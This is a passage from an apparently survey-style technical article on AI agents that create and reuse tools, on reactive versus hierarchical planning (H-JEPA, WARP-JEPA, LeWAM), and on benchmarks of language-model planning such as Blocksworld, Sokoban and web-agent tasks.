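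Agents did worse when saved tools could call other saved tools. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and its token use more than doubled. A mistake in one saved tool can cause failures in the tools that depend on it. In one case, a tool for looking up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed a second tool and then a third.

UCT gives the clearest evidence that agents can reuse saved tools many times. Its library of 207 tools covers calculations in areas such as algebra, geometry and statistics. On a test of 959 problems, the agent used 93.1% of the tools at least once, 86.0% at least five times and 77.1% at least ten times. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the model, accuracy rose from 60.2% without tools to 83.2%.

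Shen and colleagues also tested an agent that wrote code for one problem at a time and kept nothing, but this is not a fair create-and-discard control. Its code ran without prior testing, whereas UCT's tools had passed automatic tests and a review by another model. The researchers also built UCT's library beforehand from a large collection of internet data, so the two agents did not have equal resources. Frequent reuse alone doesn't show that keeping tools helps, either, because the model might have been able to write the same function again each time. In the tests by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, the system that reused its tools most often completed the fewest tasks.

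EvoSOP raised success rates by 2.5% to 13.4% on ACEBench, a set of tasks such as managing messages and ordering food. It did better than ASI, an earlier system that makes reusable tools but doesn't revise them. In one case, a tool from ASI could delete the latest message when the user wanted to delete the earliest. The comparison with ASI supports testing and revising tools, but it doesn't show the value of keeping them, because both systems keep the tools they make. EvoSOP also reran all its training tasks in every round of revision, while the plain agent had no comparable practice.

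*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether experience carries over. For each task, the system runs the original agent once, tries two revised harnesses, and combines the changes that seemed to help into a final version. It then stores that version and any lessons in a library. The next task starts from the original harness, but the system can consult the library when deciding what to change.

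One round of this improved scores by up to 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of office, web and coding tasks, and by up to 4.5 points on JobBench, a set of longer professional tasks. But it required four runs of every task, and the comparisons did not include the best of four runs by the original agent. One of the methods compared was the task-by-task revision that Wang and colleagues tested, which carries nothing forward. This is similar to a create-and-discard control, but it also revises the harness differently, so the library may not account for the whole difference.

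Xu and colleagues' best evidence that keeping created material helps later is that a library built on JobBench improved results on WorkBuddy-Bench. But the library holds instructions, notes and scripts together, so the benefit may have come from the written lessons rather than the tools. In most of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 also revised the harness for a different model, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model's advice.

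### When a kept tool pays for itself

The break-even rule for making a tool compares using it with working by hand. For an agent that can already make the tool, keeping it has to be better than writing it again. Suppose that writing the tool again costs *b*, finding and checking the saved version costs *r*, and keeping the tool in working order costs *k* in total. If *m* later tasks need the tool, keeping it is cheaper when

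*m*(*b* − *r*) > *k*

If writing the tool takes 5 minutes, finding and checking it takes 1 minute each time, and upkeep takes 20 minutes in total, keeping the tool saves time only if the agent uses it more than five times later. A stronger model that could rewrite the tool in 2 minutes would need more than twenty later uses.

This helps explain why the studies disagree, because the number of later uses, *m*, depends on how much the tasks have in common. The Amazon system that Kujanpää and colleagues built runs the same checks on thousands of alarms, so its saved tools have many later uses. The programming problems in BigCodeBench-Hard and the jobs in Terminal-Bench vary much more, so a tool made for one task will probably have few uses in others.

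Even when an agent always does the same task, written instructions may save most of the tokens that code would. *GenericAgent* (2026) had an agent repeat one research task about a software project. The first attempt used 222,203 tokens. The agent then wrote down a procedure and improved it over the next four attempts, which reduced the tokens used per attempt to 35,536. Turning the procedure into code for the sixth attempt reduced this further to 25,762.

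The effort of writing the tool again, *b*, is greater in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent first has to discover what the tool should do. Before Terra could write a useful program for the symbol game, it had to learn that symbols could match after rotation. But Klein-Seetharaman points out that most tests of tool creation use environments that models know well from training, such as ordinary programming. An agent loses little there by deleting a program it could write again from memory.

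The benefit also depends on the ability of the model using the tools. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that tools written by a model mainly helped models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. For stronger models, the benefit was small or inconsistent, and the tools sometimes made results worse. Tools written by people helped consistently. EvoSOP partly fits this pattern, because its tools were used by an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and some were made by newer models.

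In SkillCraft, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the largest token savings, which seems to contradict this, but they solved only five and two more tasks, respectively. GLM-4.7, which started from a lower score, saved a smaller share of its tokens but solved 17 more tasks. A strong model that can already do the work may use saved tools mainly to do it with fewer tokens. Suppa and Kopčan's comparisons measured how many tasks agents completed, so they wouldn't show token savings.

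## Reactive behaviour, planning and hierarchical planning

When an agent calls `compare_with_average`, it makes one decision instead of the dozen or so it would need to download, sort and average the records itself. A tool therefore affects both how far ahead an agent can plan and how many tokens it uses. Whether the agent does plan is a separate question, and the criticism that agents are merely "reactive" is hard to assess without an exact definition of the word.

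### Acting directly and acting on predictions

A reactive agent acts without comparing possible futures. If `h_t` stands for everything the agent has observed and done up to step *t*, the agent computes

`a_t = π(h_t)`

where π, the policy, is a rule that turns a history into an action. The definition puts no limit on how good the rule is. A commuter who turns left at the bakery every morning is acting reactively, and so is a chess grandmaster who plays a strong move at a glance.

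A planning agent predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and picks the one with the best outcome. It needs a world model *F*, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and a cost *C*, which measures how far a state is from the goal. To plan *H* steps ahead, it looks for the actions that minimize

`C(ŝ_H)`, where `ŝ_(t+1) = F(ŝ_t, a_t)`

The hat marks a predicted state. Someone is planning in this sense when they compare two trains to Paris and reject the later one because it would arrive after a meeting has begun.

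Yann LeCun drew the same distinction in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In what he called Mode-1, the agent estimates the state of the world and its policy produces an action directly. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, simulates it with a world model, and adjusts it until the predicted cost is low. LeCun added that the results of Mode-2 can train the policy, so that the agent later produces the same action without simulation, much as a learner driver stops having to think about each turn. The two modes can therefore lead to identical behaviour through different processes. A reactive agent may also act better than one that plans with a poor world model.

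Hierarchical planning involves at least two Mode-2 searches. The coarse search predicts a state that becomes the subgoal for the finer one. On the trip to Paris, for example, choosing the 9:10 train makes being at the station by nine the subgoal for a finer search that compares the bus with a taxi.

### Tools as macro-actions

Computer scientists have written programs that plan in layers since the 1970s. In a hierarchical task network, a person supplies a set of tasks and one or more methods for splitting each task into smaller ones. "Travel to Paris" might have one method for going by train and another for flying. The planner keeps splitting tasks until it reaches actions it can carry out directly. It checks that the conditions for each action will hold when it is carried out, and tries another method if they won't. Such a planner can work at many levels, but people usually define them.

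Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave an exact version of the macro-action, in which many small steps count as one, for agents that learn. They called it an option. An option has three parts:

- the states in which the agent can start it
- a policy that chooses the small actions while it runs
- the probability that it ends in each state it reaches

An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms and has options that take it from anywhere in a room to one of the doorways. It can then plan from doorway to doorway instead of from square to square. To do so, it needs to predict where each option will end and how much total reward it will collect, but not the individual steps.

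A reusable tool fits this definition well. The agent can start `compare_with_average` whenever it has a city and an internet connection. The tool's code handles the intermediate steps and ends by returning a number or an error. The agent can use the tool's description to predict roughly what will happen, as it would use a model of an option, so a vague description makes a tool hard to plan with as well as hard to find.

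A macro-action can also commit an agent for too long. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent with accurate estimates never does worse, on average, if it interrupts an option whenever another would be better. An agent can't do this if its harness makes the model wait for each program to finish, which is one disadvantage of packing many steps into a tool.

Tool creation gives an agent larger actions to plan with, but the agent still has to do the planning. An agent with two hundred tools is still reactive if it always calls the one whose description best matches the latest message. Likewise, an agent that loops over two hundred files has planned those steps only if it compared their likely result with the likely results of alternatives.

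### How layers shorten a search

Suppose an agent can take any of 4 actions at each step and its goal is 12 steps away. It has 4¹², or 16,777,216, sequences to choose from. Now suppose it divides the journey into three stages of 4 steps and considers four possible subgoals for the end of each stage. There are 4³, or 64, combinations of subgoals. Once the agent has chosen a combination, it has 4⁴, or 256, sequences to search in each stage. The total is

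3 × 256 + 64 = 832

which is about 20,000 times fewer.

This assumes that the agent can judge the 64 combinations with a coarse model, without working out the small steps. Without one, it could search in detail from the starting point, from each of the four subgoals at the end of the first stage, and from each of the four at the end of the second. That would take 9 × 256, or 2,304, sequences. Most of the saving therefore comes from treating the stages separately, and the coarse model adds to it.

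A flat search over 24 steps would have to consider about 281 trillion sequences. Dividing the steps into six stages with four possible subgoals each would reduce the total to 5,632, made up of 1,536 detailed sequences (6 × 256) and 4,096 combinations of subgoals (4⁶). The coarse search over subgoals makes up most of that total, which is a reason to add a third level above it.

Coarse steps can also reduce error. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the plan, a chain of twelve predictions is right 54% of the time and a chain of three 86%. The benefit disappears if predicting further ahead makes each coarse prediction much less accurate.

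This works only if the subgoals are reachable and worth reaching. "At the station by nine" is useless to someone who lives two hours away and wakes at eight, or to someone whose train leaves at 8:50. If the agent picks one bad subgoal, it wastes only 256 sequences. If none of its 64 combinations leads to the goal, the layered search fails, even though the flat search would eventually have succeeded. When the layered search succeeds, its route may still be longer than necessary, because the shortest one may not pass through any of the subgoals it considered.

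### Writing a list, following it and choosing it

Many agents write a to-do list before they start work. For example, an agent asked to move a website to a new server might write: copy the files, test the new site, switch the address, delete the old copy. The list doesn't show that the agent will follow it, or that the agent chose it by comparing its likely outcome with that of another list.

We can test whether the agent follows its list by changing the list before the agent acts on it. If we remove "test the new site" and the agent tests it anyway, the list is not controlling what the agent does, at least at that point.

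Choosing a list by comparing outcomes is harder to detect. Only choosing this way counts as planning under the definition above, because a policy can produce a list in the same way that it produces any other text. A language model was probably trained on many guides to moving websites, and it may write the steps in the usual order only because that is the most likely text. The list may still be excellent, because the people who wrote those guides had thought about what could go wrong, and the agent benefits from their planning.

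A model that reasons in text before each action, as in ReAct, may do any of these things. "The files are copied, so I should test the site" gives a reason for the next action but doesn't consider an alternative. "If I switch the address first and the new site is broken, visitors will see errors, whereas testing first takes ten minutes" compares two predicted outcomes, using the text as a rough world model. The same agent might write the first kind of sentence at one step and the second at the next, so we can't tell from the format of the harness whether an agent plans.

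Reading the agent's text isn't enough either, because a model may write out a comparison when it would have taken the same action anyway, or make a prediction internally without writing it down. A more informative test would be to tell the agent something that matters only several steps later, for instance that the new server refuses uploads once its address is live. An agent that plans should copy everything across before switching the address, while a reactive agent may discover the problem only when an upload fails. If the experimenter then reverses the rule, so that the server accepts uploads only after its address is live, the planning agent's first action should change too. The rules should be invented, because a policy could have learned the right response to familiar ones.

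A policy that generalizes very well could still pass this test by going straight from the rule to the right action. Two further observations would help show whether the agent is comparing predictions. If it is, the outcomes it predicts beforehand should usually match what happens, and it should do better when it can consider more alternatives.

An agent can also plan by creating and using a tool, such as a program that searches for a solution. The solvers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the sliding-tile game may be an example. Such programs typically work out the results of many sequences of moves and return one that reaches the goal. If these solvers did so, the agent as a whole planned, whether or not the model compared any outcomes in its own text.

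### H-JEPA, a planner with learned levels

LeCun's 2022 paper also described a planner with several levels, each predicting further ahead and in less detail than the one below. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, points out that this was a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, have since built a working version in *H-JEPA* (2026). It contains no language model and makes no tools, but it clearly plans, because every prediction and comparison in it can be inspected.

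A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to turn each camera image into a latent state, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. A predictor then estimates the next latent state, rather than the next image, from recent latent states and the actions taken. At level 1 of H-JEPA, each prediction covers five steps in the simulated environment. Level 2 has its own encoder, which turns every other latent state from level 1 into a new list of numbers, and an action encoder, which condenses the actions between those states into a macro-action of four numbers. Level 2 therefore predicts ten steps ahead at a time, level 3 twenty and level 4 forty.

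Each level learns from recordings of images and actions by reducing the prediction loss, which is the average of

`‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖²`

Here `z_t` is the latent state at that level, `a_t` is the action or macro-action, and *F* is the predictor, which also receives a little of the earlier history. The double bars denote the distance between the predicted and actual states. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same numbers, but the predictions would then be useless. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a second term, SIGReg, which penalizes latent states that don't spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. They train all the levels together, so an error at an upper level also changes the encoders below it. The training uses no rewards or labels showing which recordings went well.

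The hardest test for a flat planner was Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze. The robot has eight joints to control and receives a camera image, readings from its own body and a picture of the goal. A three-level H-JEPA starts an episode as follows.

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image at every level.
2. Level 3 looks for five macro-actions, covering 100 steps, that bring its final predicted state as close as possible to the goal.
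3. The first state in that plan, 20 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 2, which looks for two macro-actions that reach it.
4. The first state in level 2's plan, 10 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 1, which looks for ten sets of joint movements.
5. The robot carries out those ten steps, takes a new picture and plans again from the beginning.

At each level, the planner starts with many candidate sequences and uses gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the numbers in each sequence to reduce its predicted cost. It then keeps the best sequence. To check whether a lower-level plan reaches its subgoal, the planner converts the predicted state into the upper level's numbers and measures how far it is from the subgoal. If the upper level no longer records the positions of the robot's legs, the robot can arrive at a subgoal in any pose.

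As in the earlier arithmetic, a hierarchical planner has fewer numbers to choose than a flat one. A flat planner for this task makes 23 predictions, each depending on five sets of eight joint commands, so it has to choose 920 numbers. The three-level planner chooses 20 at the top, 8 in the middle and 80 at the bottom, or 108 in all.

Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with LeWM, a flat planner that is essentially H-JEPA's first level trained alone. They gave each system 50 tasks in each of four simulated environments and averaged the results over three training runs. Besides AntMaze, the environments were FourRoom, where a dot has to cross four rooms while a second dot wanders as a distraction; Cube, where a robot arm picks up and moves a block; and Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

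| Environment | Flat (LeWM) | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| FourRoom | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Push-T | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

Two levels did better than one in every environment, and on AntMaze the three-level planner also used less computation than the flat one. But the tasks were small. The AntMaze goals were three cells away, or about 82 steps for an expert, and the camera and background never changed. People also set much of the structure by choosing the number of levels, making each level's steps twice as long as those of the level below, and supplying a picture of the goal. H-JEPA learned what to record at each level and chose its own subgoals, but it did not determine how many stages a task had or where each stage should end.

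The macro-actions in H-JEPA also differ from tools. A tool stores its small steps, so an agent can reuse it without working them out again. H-JEPA's upper levels specify only where the robot should get to, and the lower levels search for new joint movements every time. This takes more computation, but it lets the same macro-action work from different starting poses.

### Layered time and layered representation

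Unlike a flat planner, H-JEPA divides a long task into shorter ones and represents the world differently at each level. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much each difference contributes.

A comparison with HWM, an earlier hierarchical planner, tested the effect of dividing up time by itself. HWM had the same training data and settings as H-JEPA, but all its levels used the latent states from level 1. It did better than the flat planner in all four environments, so dividing up time helps even when every level uses the same latent states. HWM and H-JEPA performed about equally on FourRoom and Push-T. On AntMaze, H-JEPA with three levels succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM, which puts HWM's success rate at roughly 40%.

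They then tested the representation alone by planning only with level 1 but measuring the distance to the goal in the latent states of a higher level. This gave the planner a more abstract measure of success but no subgoals. In the three-level AntMaze model, the success rate was at most 22.0%, compared with 73.3% for the full planner. In the two-level model, it was 31.3%, compared with 39.3%. On AntMaze, the large gain came from combining the abstract measure with dividing up time. The abstract measure alone did little in the three-level model, and dividing up time alone took the planner only about half of the way to the full planner's success rate.

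A likely reason is that upper levels keep different information. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts about the robot from each level's latent states. The robot's location was easy to recover at every level, but its leg positions became harder to recover higher up. Legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses a room, so their positions 20 steps ahead are hard to predict, and training on prediction favours leaving them out. In Cube and Push-T, everything moves at similar speeds, and the upper levels discarded very little. Measuring success at a higher level brought no clear benefit in those environments.

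Subgoals also give the planner better guidance. The distance to the goal, measured in level 1's latent states, may stay the same or rise even when an expert is walking the right way through a maze. Zhang and colleagues scored how consistently the distance fell along expert routes, with 1 meaning that it always fell. On AntMaze, the score was 0.48 for the distance to the final goal and 0.94 for the distance to the next subgoal. A planner that makes small adjustments in whichever direction looks better will often get stuck if it relies on the distance to the final goal.

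How useful the subgoals were depended on the training recordings. One set of AntMaze recordings showed the robot wandering in random directions, and the other showed it walking towards nearby goals. In a separate series of runs with two levels, a model trained only on the wandering succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 18% for a flat planner. The best result, 67%, came from training level 1 on the wandering and level 2 on the walks towards goals. The reverse arrangement succeeded 2% of the time. Random movement seems to teach a model what the legs can do, but very little about which places are on the way to a goal.

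### When more levels don't help

On AntMaze, success fell from 73.3% with three levels to 63.3% with four. This may be chance, because the drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs (the standard errors were 3.5 and 7.7 points). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, trained new models from the published settings and used the same kind of planner. Their success rate rose from 45.3% with two levels to 58.7% with three and 62.0% with four, but didn't reach the earlier 73.3%. Both sets of runs support the claim that three levels do better than two with this planner, but the best number of levels is still unclear.

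The collapse on Push-T is too large to be chance, and it recurred in Li and colleagues' models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of data. Training four levels requires unbroken recordings of at least 121 steps, and the Push-T recordings average 125. The four-level system had only 14% as many training clips as the flat planner, and the three-level system had 58% as many. Li and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the top level's 40-step jumps, which are too coarse to capture a disc touching and leaving a block.

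One of Zhang and colleagues' tests supports the data explanation for the four-level model. When they planned with only its bottom level, without the 40-step jumps, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the separately trained flat planner. The bottom level itself had evidently learned badly. By contrast, the three-level model succeeded 30.7% of the time with only its bottom level and 17.3% with the full hierarchy. Its upper levels made a usable planner worse, as we would expect if they were supplying bad subgoals.

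The Cube tasks are so short that the planner skips every level above the second, so the rise from 47.3% with two levels to 60.0% with three can't come from planning at a third level. It may reflect differences in training or in the number of candidates the planner considered.

### Replacing the search with suggestions

H-JEPA is slow. Li and colleagues found that its repeated adjustments took about 97% of the running time on the longer tasks, and that an AntMaze episode took 92.5 seconds with four levels. Their system, WARP-JEPA, keeps the H-JEPA world models unchanged but trains new networks to suggest plans. The top level gets 32 suggestions and each lower level gets 16. The world model predicts where each suggestion leads, and the planner picks the best one.

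Li and colleagues train the networks by rewarding mainly the best suggestion in each batch, which encourages variety, and by adding a penalty if none of the suggestions resembles what happened in the recordings. The planner still falls back on a few rounds of adjustment near the end of an episode. The table compares success rates on AntMaze, and its last two columns give the time per episode in Li and colleagues' runs.

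| Levels | Adjustment (Zhang and colleagues) | Adjustment (Li and colleagues) | Suggestions | Time with adjustment | Time with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.3% | 45.3% | 78.7% | 78.9 s | 5.7 s |
| 3 | 73.3% | 58.7% | 80.7% | 84.3 s | 6.2 s |
| 4 | 63.3% | 62.0% | 84.0% | 92.5 s | 7.2 s |

With suggestions, two levels did nearly as well as four, and the remaining differences are within the variation between runs. The extra levels in H-JEPA therefore seem to have helped partly by making up for a weak search. Li and colleagues didn't test a flat planner with suggestions, so their results don't show whether two levels are better than one once the search is good.

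An experiment on Push-T varied the number of top-level suggestions, which comes close to comparing reactive and planned action. With one suggestion, the top level does what its network proposes, and the system succeeded in 18.7% of 150 tasks. With 4 suggestions it succeeded in 38.7%, with 8 in 42.0% and with 32 in 48.0%. The single suggestion was at a slight disadvantage, because the network had learned to produce 32 that complement one another. Still, comparing predicted outcomes clearly helped, but only when the candidates were sensible. When the planner chose from 32 random sequences, it completed none of the tasks.

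A thorough search can also exploit mistakes in the world model. On Push-T, the adjustment method found plans with a median predicted cost of 16.9, compared with 215.0 for the expert's actions (lower is better), yet it completed only 42.0% of the tasks. WARP-JEPA's plans had a predicted cost of 73.7 and succeeded slightly more often. When Li and colleagues improved those plans with five rounds of adjustment, the predicted cost fell to 23.2, but success did not reliably increase. Beyond a certain point, the search was finding actions with low predicted costs only because the model's predictions were wrong.

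### Long tasks without a hierarchy

Better action proposals can also help a flat planner reach distant goals. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict the next latent state and propose actions. It has a single set of latent states and no subgoals. To plan, it proposes a short sequence of actions, predicts the result, and repeats from there until the plan is complete. It builds many plans at once this way, adjusts each slightly and keeps the best.

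Fu and colleagues compared it with LeWM, which in their tests searched for actions by sampling at random, keeping the best and sampling again near those. In Scene, a robot arm operates a drawer, a window and buttons. In Puzzle, the arm has to press buttons whose states affect one another. The table shows success rates for goals 25 or 100 steps away.

| Task | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps | LeWM, 100 steps |
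|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 94.7% | 68.7% | 43.3% | 2.7% |
| Cube | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Scene | 82.7% | 44.7% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Puzzle | 74.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

At 100 steps, LeWAM averaged 46.2% and LeWM averaged 10.9%. These gains came without hierarchy, so adding layers is not the only way to plan further ahead. Good suggestions narrow the search in a similar way to ruling out actions. In the earlier arithmetic, an agent that could rule out two of its four actions at every step would have 2¹², or 4,096, sequences to search instead of 16.8 million.

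This approach has limits. On Puzzle, LeWAM's success rate fell from 74.0% at 25 steps to 14.0% at 50 and 3.3% at 100. Subgoals seem well suited to this task, which depends on pressing buttons in the right order. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a high-level planner in future work but have not tested one.

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking LeWAM against H-JEPA, because the two studies used different recordings and search methods. Both tested LeWM, a flat planner, on Push-T with goals 75 steps away, and it succeeded 3.3% of the time in Fu and colleagues' tests and 40.0% in Zhang and colleagues'. Since results for the same planner differ that much, a comparison between the studies is weak evidence about the value of a hierarchy.

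LeWAM allows a direct comparison of LeCun's two modes, because the same network can either carry out its first proposal directly or use it in planning. Across four tasks, acting directly succeeded 86.7% of the time on average. Planning raised that average, and on Push-T it added 14.7 percentage points. A good policy can therefore succeed at short tasks most of the time without planning, and prediction can correct some of its mistakes.

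### Tests with real robots

Nobody has yet run H-JEPA on a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-level version on DROID, a collection of videos of people operating robot arms by remote control in varied rooms and lighting, with different objects. The system received the first and last images of 16 short clips and planned the movement between them. They scored how closely the planned path matched the human operator's, with 0% for not moving and 100% for an exact match. H-JEPA scored higher than HWM and the flat planner, but it needed additional training to infer the action that connects two successive states. Without this training, the system recorded the room, which is easy to predict, and failed to track the arm.

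A plan can score well on this measure and still fail. When Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on the simulated Cube tasks, no plan below a certain score succeeded, but most plans above it also failed. For example, a planned path might match the operator's almost exactly but have the gripper close a centimetre from the object.

Fu and colleagues did test LeWAM on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks. It succeeded 16 times at picking up and placing a T-shaped block, 8 times at pushing one into position and 6 times at stacking rolls of tape. Its average success rate was 33.3%, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established method that learns to imitate demonstrations. However, LeWAM carried out its proposed actions directly in these tests, without comparing predicted outcomes, so the robot was acting reactively by the definition above.

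## How well language-model agents plan

Researchers cannot yet inspect language models as completely as they can inspect H-JEPA, so they mostly study how the models plan by observing their behavior. They set problems that are hard to solve without thinking ahead, or they separate the plan from the actions to find out where a failure began.

### From five blocks to several hundred

The classic test of planning is a puzzle called Blocksworld. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it, lettered blocks stand in stacks, and the planner has to rearrange them into a given pattern. Its four actions are picking up a block, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. The planner can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

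In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues included Blocksworld in PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. The largest Blocksworld problems had five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, but the models of the time did badly. They did even worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but gives everything unrelated names. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the renaming tests how far a model relies on common-sense knowledge. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that the models could not simulate how actions change the world and were instead retrieving plans imperfectly from memory.

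Newer models have surpassed those results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and had to write the whole plan without tools. A program then checked whether the plan worked. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, two conventional planning programs that search through possible actions, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

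| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The models may have seen similar puzzles in training, but memory alone doesn't seem to explain these scores. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the original puzzle behind the random names for four of the eight kinds, and never did for the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group when they were disguised. If it had relied on recognizing the puzzles, the disguise should have lowered its score more in the group it didn't recognize.

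The disguise does make models use more reasoning tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on disguised problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve Mystery Blocksworld, far more than it needed for the ordinary version.

Conventional planners still need much less computation, typically taking seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues turned tools off, so their results show what a model can do alone. An agent with a terminal might do better, because it could install a conventional planner and run it.

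### Following a recipe or searching

A long, correct plan doesn't prove that the model compared different courses of action. One simple recipe solves every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. A model that knows this recipe can write hundreds of correct steps without considering an alternative. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used it.

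The length of a plan gives a better clue. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model, on problems for which they could calculate the shortest solution. The goal was to build a tower from a set of target blocks *T*, no two of which started in the same stack. If depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the shortest plan has this many actions:

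2 × Σ depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each target except the bottom one, which stays where it is. Three targets with 3, 0 and 2 blocks on top therefore take 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

Gemini found plans of this minimum length for some problems with more than 100 targets. But here too, it only needed to follow a recipe of uncovering each target in turn and adding it to the tower. Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each starting stack, which makes the order of moves matter more. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It found a shortest plan for 10% of the problems, down from 21%. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Gemini's successful plans in the easier version were always as short as possible. Even so, the results suggest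 that Gemini had an efficient routine for targets in separate stacks and used a cruder one when that no longer worked.

Corrêa and colleagues also used Sokoban, a puzzle that is harder to solve by following a fixed procedure. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini had to write out each solution without seeing the effect of any move, so it was probably looking ahead to some extent, though less effectively than Scorpion Maidu.

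Models that do well on formal puzzles may still plan poorly when they have to work out the situation from images. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is separate from PlanBench, tests how well 28 models that accept images answer questions about physical settings. In multi-step planning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0, Claude Opus 4.8 63.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.9.

### Good plans that agents fail to carry out

A planner solving a puzzle knows exactly what each action will do, but a button on a website may not do what the agent expects, so a good plan can still fail. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) therefore scores three stages separately. In high-level planning, the agent lists subgoals, such as filtering the results by price. In low-level execution, it turns each subgoal into clicks and typing. If it repeatedly fails to reach a subgoal, it moves to replanning and revises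 the rest of the plan or starts again.

To test execution separately from planning, researchers gave agents plans based on experts' notes for 104 tasks on live websites. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. Most attempts failed even with a correct plan, so execution was the main limit on success.

Execution was a bigger problem than the models' own plans. GPT-5 nano did only slightly worse with plans it wrote in PDDL than with human-written ones. Its plans in ordinary language worked less well and were longer, averaging 5.5 subgoals compared with 3.0 in the human plans. During execution, 34.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page. When it went straight to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time.

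One round of replanning raised the success rate, even though the new plans matched the human plans less closely. This suggests that a plan that suits a person may not suit an agent, so the human plans may not have been the best ones for this test. "Execution" here also includes some planning, because an agent given a subgoal such as limiting a search to Audis made between 1992 and 2015 must still work out a sequence of clicks. Some of the failures may therefore have come from poor planning at this lower level.

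All three models were small and inexpensive, and they read the pages as text. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded. Larger models may be better at execution, in which case planning would account for a larger share of their failures.

### When agents have to find their tools

An agent can't plan every step in advance if it doesn't know which tools exist. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this situation on 327 shopping tasks with 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others. For example, one takes the name of a product and a shop and returns whether the product is in stock. The agent starts each task with some information and needs at least five tool calls to get the information the task requires.

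The agent searches the collection for tools, and each search returns up to 30. It can search for tools that use the information it has, tools that produce the information it needs, or both at once. It has 100 turns to search, call tools and answer.

Searching backwards from the goal gives the agent subgoals. If the tool for checking a refund requires an order number, the agent knows to look for an order number. Across ten models, those that did a larger share of their searches backwards tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.80). Llama 3.1 8B searched forwards more than 16 times as often as backwards and solved nothing, but it is a small model, so its way of searching may not be why it failed.

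| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Relevant share of the kinds of information found | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 19.6 | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 31.4 | 65.6% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 57.9 | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 22.9 | 72.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.07% | 10.8 | 71.3% | 51.7% |

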